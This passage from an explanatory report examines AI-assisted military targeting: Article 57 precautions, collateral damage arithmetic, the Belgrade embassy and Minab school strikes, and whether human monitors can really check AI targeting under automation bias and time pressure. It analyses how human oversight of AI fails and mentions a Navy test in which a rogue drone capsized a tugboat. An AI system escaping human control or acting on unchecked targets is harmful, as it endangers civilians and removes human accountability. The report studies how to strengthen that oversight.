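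The estimate can also be wrong about the harm. It leaves out secondary explosions, an obvious danger at an arms depot, and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers passing the target. It also assumes that the weapon works. The 2015 rules allowed analysts to use imagery up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, so a clinic that opened a month before the strike might not appear. The Joint Chiefs also noted that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentified targets, an error that can occur even when the analyst calculates the bomb's effects correctly.

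The model may also be biased. Defense Daily has reported an argument that it should be recalibrated, because overestimating casualties stops strikes unnecessarily, while underestimating them leads commanders to approve strikes that are more dangerous than they seem.

### The precautions in order

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and sets out particular steps:

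1. **Verify the target.** Attackers must do everything feasible to check that it is a military objective. In July 2023 the Pentagon added a section to its manual on the "obligation to take feasible precautions" to verify targets, as the Department of Defense announced.
2. **Choose the means and method.** Attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it. They might change the weapon, the hour or the direction of attack, move the aimpoint, or set the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground.
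3. **Refrain.** They must not launch an attack if they expect excessive harm.
4. **Cancel or suspend.** They must stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, has special protection, or cannot be hit without excessive harm.
5. **Warn.** They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Article 57 also requires attackers who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The United States has long maintained that this duty is not absolute.

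The US government accepts that the law requires feasible precautions, but distinguishes them from extra steps that its forces take as policy. For example, a commander's promise to call off any strike expected to kill even one civilian would be a policy, and a later commander could withdraw it. Just Security noted that the December 2016 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual explained this difference at greater length. The revision's examples of precautions include warnings, casualty assessments and analysis of which weapon to use (Defence Online, 2016). For human shields, it said feasible precautions "must be taken", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*.

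"Feasible" precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use this definition and judge feasibility by the information reasonably available at the time. Another drone pass that takes ten minutes is feasible if the depot will still be there, but may not be if the enemy is about to launch the rockets. Feasibility does not limit the duty to refrain from an attack, because not attacking is always possible.

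Commanders must take precautions even when the expected civilian harm is not excessive. If two proportionate attacks would achieve the same result, but one would kill eight civilians and the other would kill one, the commander must choose the attack that kills fewer. Just Security's article on proportionality criticizes the US manual for tying precautions too closely to proportionality, which could obscure this duty.

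### The depot by day and by night

Staff expect 30 civilians in the clinic by day and two at night. The clinic has one floor of 3,000 square feet, so it holds ten people per 1,000 square feet by day. The commander has three weapons available, each a bomb or missile that would explode inside the warehouse. Their radii here are invented.

| Weapon and radius | Estimated casualties by day | Estimated casualties at night |
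|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, 70 meters | 30 | 2 |
| Smaller bomb, 50 meters | 8 | 1 |
| Small missile, 25 meters | Clinic outside the radius | Clinic outside the radius |

The large bomb's inner zone extends 35 meters and reaches the clinic, so the casualty factor is 1. The smaller bomb's inner zone stops at 25 meters. Its factor is 0.25, which gives 7.5 casualties by day, rounded up to eight.

Software can produce this table in seconds. It can also add more hours and weapons, work out when the clinic is emptiest, and estimate how many rockets each weapon would destroy. If the small missile at night would work as well as any other option, the choice requires little weighing of lives. The commander must use that missile if feasible, because it is expected to cause the least harm.

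Suppose instead that the small missile would destroy only a third of the rockets, and that intelligence suggests the brigade will collect them before dark. The commander could then use the smaller bomb now, with eight expected casualties, or wait and risk a rocket attack on friendly troops. Software can estimate the chance that the brigade comes early and the number of soldiers the rockets might kill, but a person must decide whether eight casualties among patients and nurses would be excessive compared with the benefit of preventing that attack.

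The law of war sets no fixed ratio between military advantage and civilian deaths. A programmer could write one into the software, for example by specifying that destroying 50 rockets justifies one civilian death. The system would then give a clear answer, but only because the programmer had made the value judgment in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the particular attack. A commander who accepted the answer without reviewing that ratio would be relying on the programmer's judgment.

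The table also understates the risk to the clinic because it leaves out the rockets inside the warehouse. If they explode, even the small missile could destroy the clinic. The commander should ask weapons specialists for a separate estimate of that risk and consider striking the brigade's trucks on an empty road after they leave. A telephone warning could clear the clinic, but it might also prompt the brigade to move the rockets, so the commander has to judge whether circumstances permit a warning.

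Dropping the large bomb at noon would be the easiest option to rule out. If waiting until night would lose little, the commander would endanger 28 more people for almost no gain by striking at noon. A night strike on the depot would be much easier to defend, provided the specialists think the clinic would survive the secondary explosions.

### How the error in Belgrade passed every check

These comparisons all assume that the clinic and the depot are at the locations recorded in the database. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 meters away. US officials gave their account of the bombing to China in June and to Congress in July. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999)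 reproduces the June presentation.

CIA officers had the street address of the target headquarters but not its coordinates. None of their three maps showed the headquarters or the Chinese embassy's current site. One officer therefore estimated the headquarters' position with a technique soldiers use to locate distant objects on land, which gives only approximate results. CIA director George Tenet explained to Congress how the mistake survived several reviews (Tenet 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). Deputy defense secretary John Hamre described the Pentagon's role (Hamre 1999, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*).

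| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings on the target | Nobody asked how the officer had located the building |
| Search for protected sites nearby | Every relevant database still had the embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away |
| Review by the military headquarters in Europe and the Joint Staff | Staff compared the coordinates with a database entry that repeated the same location |
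| Senior approval | Officials examined the agency's role in the war and the likely damage, but assumed that the location was right |

The collateral damage assessment found no sensitive sites in the area. The analysts had followed the required method, but their data was incomplete. The review was circular because it checked the faulty data against itself. More reviewers would not have helped if they had all used the same databases.

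Some US officials had visited the embassy at its new address, and a 1997 intelligence report contained that address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet said that staff built the databases to catalog targets, not places to avoid. Hess (2000) reports in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that Tenet had raised the poor state of intelligence databases in a secret document two months before the bombing.

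An intelligence officer's warnings could also have stopped the attack. On 4 May the officer, who had learned of the proposed target by chance, called the task force in Naples to say that the headquarters was a block away from the marked building. He found supporting evidence that evening but left for training before passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The people there thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters, and no senior manager heard of the problem in time.

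Hamre called it the only such case among more than 900 targets. He proposed that target files should show how staff located each building, so that approving officers could question a weak method. That remedy also suits AI, because a note that the location came from a three-year-old map is much more useful than a confidence score or an icon on a map.

### Stopping an attack that software has started

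The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest one to meet when using what the doctrine calls "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the AI only starts a search or proposes a target, there is no attack to cancel yet, and a commander can still weigh the civilian harm before approving one. But if the AI starts the engagement, the person monitoring it may be the only one who can stop the attack.

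A monitor who can stop an attack has not necessarily weighed the expected civilian harm. Article 57 requires people to assess that harm before launch and to cancel the attack if the facts turn out to be different. If a commander has approved a strike on the depot, the monitor can check whether anything has changed, such as an ambulance arriving. If software chose the depot by itself, nobody may have considered the clinic, and the monitor would have to make the whole proportionality judgment while the missile was in the air.

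Narrow limits on where the system may attack would let a commander weigh civilian harm in advance for targets on an empty plain, but not for depots in towns, where the harm varies from street to street.

To carry out the duty to cancel, the monitor needs to know:

- what the target is and what evidence supports that identification
- what advantage the commander expects, and how much civilian harm the commander accepted for it
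- what is around the target now
- how much time remains before the weapon can no longer be stopped, and where it will go if the monitor diverts it

The monitor also needs the authority to act, because one who must first get a colonel's approval is little better placed than the intelligence officer calling Naples. In remarks published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, a speaker argued that precautions are a continuous duty that sometimes lasts into the attack and falls on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take them. Some parties to Additional Protocol I have declared that certain precautions apply only above a certain level of command, but the speaker rejected that limit.

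A commander must take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon. The law does not specify how long an attack must remain stoppable, and it does not ban artillery shells, which nobody can recall. But being able to cancel an attack matters more when civilians can arrive while the weapon is in flight. Over an empty sea, a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may be acceptable. On the clinic's street, the commander should use a weapon that someone can divert until shortly before impact, if one is available and would work.

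Suppose the missile takes 90 seconds to reach the depot and the monitor can divert it until ten seconds before impact. An ambulance appears 40 seconds before impact, and the video arrives five seconds late. That leaves the monitor 25 seconds to notice the ambulance, understand what it means and send the command, before allowing for reaction time or the tendency to trust the machine. If the monitor is also watching four other attacks, they may not divert the missile in time, even though the system allows it.

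Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to check it. A commander cannot solve this by giving the person monitoring an attack less information. Article 57 requires cancelling an attack when a problem "becomes apparent", and a blank screen would hide any problem from that person, but a commander who chose one when live video was feasible would already have failed to take a precaution.

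Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 does not require a human to take the precautions, so software could cancel an attack. This is a good idea in some cases. If a commander has accepted a risk to two civilians and the missile's camera detects a third, the software can divert the missile faster than any person could. It does not have to judge whether three deaths would be excessive, because it is only enforcing the commander's limit. Letting software continue an attack after circumstances change is different, because someone must then judge whether the new harm is acceptable. A system could safely have more freedom to stop an attack than to start one, although an enemy who learned the rule might try to trigger cancellations.

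The doctrine's wording may matter less if the Pentagon plans to go beyond monitoring. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, retold Bloomberg's story in Chinese in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). Its version includes a line saying that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. A state outlet's translated retelling is weak evidence of the doctrine's text. But if the line is accurate, the drafters considered systems that might leave any cancellation of an attack to the software.

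### When using AI may become a precaution

AI could spare civilians at several points where the existing method fails. Since misidentification causes most incidents, better identification could prevent more harm than a better blast model. Software that searched old intelligence reports might have found the embassy's new address. AI could also count the people who visit a clinic over several weeks, which should be more accurate than using a table of typical densities. It could compare past estimates with the results of strikes to correct the model's bias. Maven's algorithms have already detected a farmer in a strike zone well before the people watching did.

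If a commander has software that reliably finds people near a target, and can run it in a minute without endangering the mission, failing to run it could arguably violate the duty to take feasible precautions. Lawyers have made similar arguments about precision-guided weapons. The law does not require every army to buy them, but a commander who has one ready and no good reason to save it may have to use it for attacks near civilians.

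The argument depends on evidence that the software works in the conditions at hand. A tool that finds people in the desert may miss them under trees, and a commander who relied on it when it found no one could cause more harm than one who sent another drone. Feasibility also depends on a force's resources, so a duty to use such tools would require more of the Pentagon than of an army with little surveillance equipment, as the rule on feasible precautions already does.

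Even if AI reduces the civilian harm from each strike, it could increase the total. If better software halved the expected civilian deaths per strike but let commanders order three times as many strikes, total expected deaths would rise by half. The proportionality rule would not necessarily prevent this, because commanders apply it to each attack separately, and each one might pass. The Pentagon could use the time that AI saves to make more checks or to attack more targets, and the doctrine's reported aim to "increase the tempo of operations" suggests the latter.

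The argument also supports using AI to check attacks more than using it to start them. A commander can use software to search for civilians, embassies recorded at the wrong location, and safer weapons, and still decide whether to strike. The need to protect people gives a commander a strong reason to let software start an attack only when waiting for a person would take too long, as when a missile is about to hit a ship.

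## Checking whether a human monitor can exercise judgment

Senior officials usually answer questions about AI in targeting by saying who decides. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a clip played on Democracy Now! that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements would be true whether an officer spent an hour or 20 seconds on each target, but an officer who spent only 20 seconds would be unlikely to catch a mistake.

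In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked Congress to guarantee operators "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". A monitor also needs to know when the software tends to be wrong, to be able to stop it without fearing a reprimand, and to have a stop button that works. A tester can check each of these five conditions without first defining judgment.

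| Condition | How to test it | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Measure how long people need to get hard cases right, and compare that with the time they will have | Reviews take the same few seconds whether the case is easy or hard |
| Independent information | Give the monitor a target whose database entry is wrong | The monitor sees only the evidence that the software chose |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Add snow, smoke or unfamiliar vehicles, and see whether the monitor checks more carefully | The monitor trusts the system equally in conditions where nobody has tested it |
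| Authority to refuse | Ask what happened to the last people who refused | The rejection rate is near zero, or only refusals need a written explanation |
| A working way to stop the system | Rehearse stops with delayed video and a weak radio link | Commands to stop arrive too late in drills |

The directive's rules on displays and training help meet some of these conditions, but an office could follow those rules and still give a monitor too little time or too many weapons to watch.

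A near-zero rejection rate is easy to spot, but it means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and reviewers reject ten. If 100 of the proposals were wrong, at least 90 wrong targets got through. If only five were wrong, the ten rejections could include all of them. The Pentagon has not published an estimate of the software's error rate for the war with Iran.

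Testers can solve this problem by planting errors. Airport screeners already see fake images of weapons among the real X-rays, so supervisors know what share the screeners catch. In an exercise, a command could add a clinic labeled as a depot, or an ally's tank labeled as an enemy's, to the proposed targets and count how many of these errors the reviewers stop. It should also count the valid targets they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

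### How much time each target gets

The average time available for each target depends on how many reviewers are on duty and how many targets they must handle:

seconds per target = (reviewers on duty × 86,400) ÷ targets per day

| Targets per day | One approver | Ten teams | Teams needed to give each target 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340, the average in the war with Iran | about 4 minutes | about 42 minutes | 8 |
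| 1,000, the total for the first day | about 86 seconds | about 14 minutes | 21 |
| 5,000, Maven's reported capacity | about 17 seconds | about 3 minutes | 105 |

The calculation assumes that every team works around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, keeping ten teams on duty would take 30 crews. A reviewer may also have to check several kinds of software output in that time.

These figures bound the time available for each review but do not measure how long anyone spent on one. US forces have struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day, and analysts probably vetted most of those targets before the war began. An approver with 86 seconds is much better placed to confirm that nothing has changed since a month-long study than to study a building for the first time.

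The 4,000 dynamic targets in Iran better indicate the pressure on reviewers, because staff had less time to prepare for them. They averaged about 105 a day over the 38 days, which would give a single approver almost 14 minutes for each, or ten teams sharing the work more than two hours. Nobody would have to rush at that average rate, but targets do not arrive evenly. If 50 of a day's 105 appeared within one hour, a single approver would have 72 seconds for each, and some would move before the approver reached them.

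A monitor's time limit, by contrast, runs from the moment the system shows an attack to the last moment when the monitor can stop it. If a monitor has 60 seconds to stop an attack and needs 20 to check it, the monitor can check three attacks that start together. A fourth would go ahead unchecked, even if those four were the only attacks that day.

### Automation bias in experiments

Extra time helps only if people use it to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a school that the software has labeled a barracks. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. Errors of omission are especially dangerous in a monitored system because the attack continues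 if the monitor does nothing.

In 2022, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition of the directive, and Georgetown researcher Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on the subject, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant practiced on five pictures of aircraft, then classified ten more as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and some pictures showed only part of the aircraft.

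In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers more likely to follow bad advice.

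In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' model gives rates of about 8% and 18%.

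As a commander would want, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Better training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment could not isolate its effect. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, although their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

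Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of trials, but this finding needs more caution. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change the answer. If so, the figure greatly overstates how often people distrusted correct advice.

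The experiment is better evidence about approving targets than about monitoring attacks. It measured only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to act without advice. They also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more independent than an analyst whose screen shows a label from the start, and no lives depended on the participants' answers.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to take care over unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Some studies did find the bias in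 experts doing realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker.

A trained targeting analyst may therefore resist bad advice better than most participants in these studies. But the analyst works under pressures that few experiments reproduce. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under stress, under time pressure and within a military hierarchy. The tests also miss the gradual loss of skill among operators who rely on software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias is worst where speed matters most. That is plausible, though an experiment with seven-second decisions about pictures is very different from combat.

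### Why better software can make a worse monitor

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A monitor who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

Suppose software is wrong about one target in 20 and the monitor catches half of the errors. The errors that get through then make up 2.5% of all the software's targets. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 100, the monitor may relax and catch only a tenth of the errors, but the share that gets through still falls to 0.9%. A command would be right to use the better software, because civilians are safer with it, but wrong to keep describing the monitor as an important safeguard, because nearly all of the safety now comes from the software.

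Reading the software's explanations does not necessarily keep a monitor alert. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic explanations and hard-to-follow ones could both increase misplaced trust. Language models can make the problem worse. According to Opinio Juris, developers tune many of them to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference. An officer who asks why a house is on the target list may get a fluent paragraph that repeats the original error.

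### Two air defense failures with opposite causes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members in all. A battery's computer had classified the returning Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew fired. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described a chain of failures that included poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak awareness of what else was in the sky, and problems with procedures, displays, software and the operators' trust in the system.

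The people at the batteries lacked the time and information they needed to correct the error. They had to decide quickly because a real anti-radar missile could have killed them. More time alone might not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew also needed reliable outside information about where friendly aircraft were flying. Officials who cite missile defense as the easy case for human monitoring should take these incidents seriously, because Patriot was being used for missile defense.

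In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, made the opposite mistake. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down. All 290 people aboard died.

The two cases show why monitors should not be judged by how often they overrule the machine. The Vincennes crew would have looked independent by that measure. In both cases, the people needed a quick way to check the identification against information they had good reason to trust.

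### Lavender and the reported 20-second reviews

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and that officers treated its output as if it were a human decision.

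The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They attribute the way officers used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of individual reviews, so the 20-second figure is weak evidence of how long Israeli officers usually took.

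If Kahn and colleagues are right, the case is still a warning, but about the rules for strikes rather than inattentive analysts. An analyst with half an hour for each name could not do much good if the rules allowed a strike on the basis of a certain score alone. The fault would lie with the commanders who set that score. A tester who measured only review times would miss this problem, so the test of a monitor's authority to refuse should include the written rules the monitor works under.

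### Fewer cross-checks

Manson worries that people involved in US targeting are losing the ability to check the process behind each decision, even though a commander makes the final call. In GZERO Media's summary of her view, that ability is "quietly eroding" as the process speeds up. She adds that the military does not yet have adequate fixes for the known faults of language models. Her account rests on interviews and does not establish how many checks staff used to make or how many they have dropped. The Pentagon could find out from Maven's records of what each user opened before clicking "accept".

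Oliverio reported that on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses listed there include Feldstein, staff from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the ethicist Joe Chapa. None of the five represented the Pentagon. The commission put Abraham's article on Lavender in the hearing's record.

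DiNapoli similarly worries that talk of the loop encourages policymakers to "slap a human in" the process, a phrase he borrows from other scholars. The witnesses' warning is consistent with research on automation bias, but it concerns how people use their power to approve, so testing reviewers would check it better than hearing more testimony.

In July, three House members proposed the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would address weak cross-checks by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a second source for the law's first five years. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the bill as ensuring that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The bill's text requires less, because it accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and oversight could mean only monitoring.

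The second source is the more useful part because it would give the monitor something to compare with the software's output. But the bill's wording excludes only sources "generated exclusively by AI". An analyst's report based largely on an AI summary might qualify, as might an old map that a person drew, even if the software had relied on the same map. A better rule would require a second source whose information did not come from the first.

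### What defenders of faster targeting get right

Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, a defense technology executive, argue in Small Wars Journal that critics expect too much of the person at the end of the process. That person may have been awake for 18 hours, be under fire and have only seconds to confirm the software's output. They warn that the final click may "become a ritual". Their argument does not depend on Poynton's business interests, and critics of AI targeting make the same point about rubber-stamping.

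Wesley and Poynton also note that people make many mistakes without AI. They cite General John Murray, the former head of Army Futures Command, who said the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The two figures probably come from different tests, and neither measures how well a gunner or an algorithm can tell whether a vehicle is a lawful target. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that a tired gunner would judge more safely than an algorithm.

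The gunner can still be useful even though he is far less accurate than the software. Suppose the software is 98.8% accurate on both kinds of object in the earlier district of 50 military and 950 civilian ones. It flags about 49 military objects and 11 civilian ones. If the gunner then checks those flags with 80% accuracy, about 40 military objects and two civilian ones remain. He removes most of the civilian objects but also rejects about ten real targets. This works only if his mistakes are independent of the software's. If he trusts the software's label, all 11 civilian objects stay on the list.

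Wesley and Poynton draw another lesson from self-driving cars and suggest judging a machine by its results under defined conditions. A study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver found that they had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The principle is sound, but to apply it to targeting, the Pentagon would need a count of wrong strikes with and without AI, and nobody has published one.

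Speed can also leave people more time to think. The Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment" and had cut the work of synchronizing targeting from weeks to hours (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Suppose ten teams handle 1,000 targets a day, of which 900 are easy. If each easy target takes two minutes, the teams can spend about two hours on each of the 100 hard ones. If they split their time equally, every target would get 14 minutes, which is more than a missile launcher in an empty desert needs but perhaps far too little for a house in a city.

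For this to work, someone must recognize the hard cases. If the software sorts the targets, it may put a school in the easy pile because an old database lists it as a barracks. A command should send a random sample of the easy targets for full review, and treat any target near civilians as hard, whatever confidence score the software gives it. The command must also avoid using the hours saved to strike more targets. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the military is choosing how fast to do something dangerous.

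Training and design are the most practical responses. The West Point results suggest that cadets can learn to give more weight to a well-tested system than to an untested one. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the best designs pushed people to question the output and verify it independently. A screen could show the drone video first and ask the analyst what is in it before revealing the software's label. That would slow the analyst by a few seconds but produce a second opinion that the label hadn't influenced. Training cannot make up for having too little time to check the output.

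### Which forms of monitoring pass

Monitoring a *search* can meet all five conditions fairly easily, because redirecting an unarmed drone late wastes little more than fuel. The monitor should also examine some of the places the software excluded from the search.

Monitoring of *target nominations* passes this check only if a target stays off the list when the monitor does nothing. A named person should therefore open each file and check the target against a separate source before the nomination goes forward. The software would still start the nomination, but a human in the loop would have to complete it.

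Automatic missile defense can meet the requirement for human judgment if the commander exercises that judgment before switching the system on. Because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the commander should have current information from outside the battery on friendly and civilian aircraft, and a rehearsed procedure for switching to manual control when that information is unavailable or unreliable.

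An attack that proceeds unless somebody stops it is the hardest kind to justify. It might be justifiable in the case Wesley and Poynton propose, in which a commander authorizes attacks on enemy armor in a defined area for one hour and sets the conditions for aborting them. The area would have to be free of civilians and friendly forces, and the monitor would need live video and few enough weapons to check every attack. Drills would also have to show that stop commands work, because controls sometimes fail. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* mentions a US Navy test in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize.

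To make such a system safer when the monitor is overloaded, designers could have the weapon hold or turn away unless the monitor has opened the live picture and confirmed that the attack may continue. If the monitor missed an alert, the military would then lose a target instead of killing a family. Losing a target is usually acceptable in an offensive strike, but it may not be when a ship is defending itself against a missile ten seconds away.

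On present evidence, monitoring alone should fail the test for attacks in a town or against individual people. The facts that make a target lawful can change too quickly, the monitor may have to weigh civilian harm that nobody considered before launch, and no published experiment shows that people can do this reliably during an attack. Wesley and Poynton also want the strongest requirements for direct human review in populated areas and when a system selects people as targets. For the depot beside the clinic, the software should find the depot, assemble the evidence and wait for a person to order the strike.

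## Investigating a strike and assigning responsibility

Some strikes will hit the wrong building even when a person orders every strike, and investigators then have to find out why. The most important recent case is the US strike of 28 February 2026 on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Nine months later, the Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders depend largely on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

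### The strike on the school in Minab

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian force that answers to the supreme leader. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the Iranians separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. They put up a fence, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Commercial satellite images showed the changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign forces for the Pentagon, still labeled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to produce target coordinates without checking it against recent imagery.

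Three missiles hit the compound in quick succession during morning lessons. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Munitions experts identified fragments consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate.

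Reported death tolls differ. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In July 2026, 25 Democratic U.S. senators wrote to Hegseth that at least 175 people had reportedly been killed, about 120 of them children.

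Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Even if he is right about the location, the school itself was not a lawful target. The base could have been one, but commanders would have had to weigh the children's lives before attacking it. Nobody who approved the strike appears to have known that children were there.

### Reporting the strike and opening an inquiry

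Under the Pentagon's Law of War Program, service members, civilian employees and contractors must report any incident that credible information suggests may have violated the law of war. They normally report through the chain of command, but can go to a military lawyer, the military police or an inspector general instead. A separate instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs requires both reporting and investigation. Just Security points out that a credible allegation, without proof of a violation, is enough to trigger the duty to investigate.

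Several kinds of inquiry can follow a strike. Intelligence analysts assess what the weapon hit. A commander can appoint an officer to run an administrative investigation, which establishes the facts and may recommend discipline or changes in procedure. If there is evidence of a crime, criminal investigators can take over and prosecutors can bring the case to a court-martial.

Analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, and their work indicated that US forces were responsible. The Pentagon gave the main investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. According to Cohen, Central Command then held on to the report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who still described the investigation as "ongoing" in July.

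Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

A third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claims about US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, said the investigation had to replace the usual review because it needed to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike.

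The official's explanation is somewhat persuasive, since the DIA had mislabeled the building. But the general could have treated a DIA review as evidence from an interested party. Commanders who were still ordering strikes also needed to know which other files might be wrong, and Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews.

Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American. In July he said he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report", although he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been to blame. The UN human rights chief has called for an independent investigation.

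Congress has few quick ways to force disclosure. The senators asked for the complete report, a public version and a corrective action plan by 20 July. AP (2026) reported in June that a draft of the defense bill would block much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, but the bill is not yet law.

### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices

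An investigation of one strike does little to improve later ones unless someone is responsible for acting on its findings. The Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm in 2022 and opened its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023. The center had 40 civilian staff at its peak. It trained 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and other departments before the Pentagon sidelined the work and cut the staff in 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

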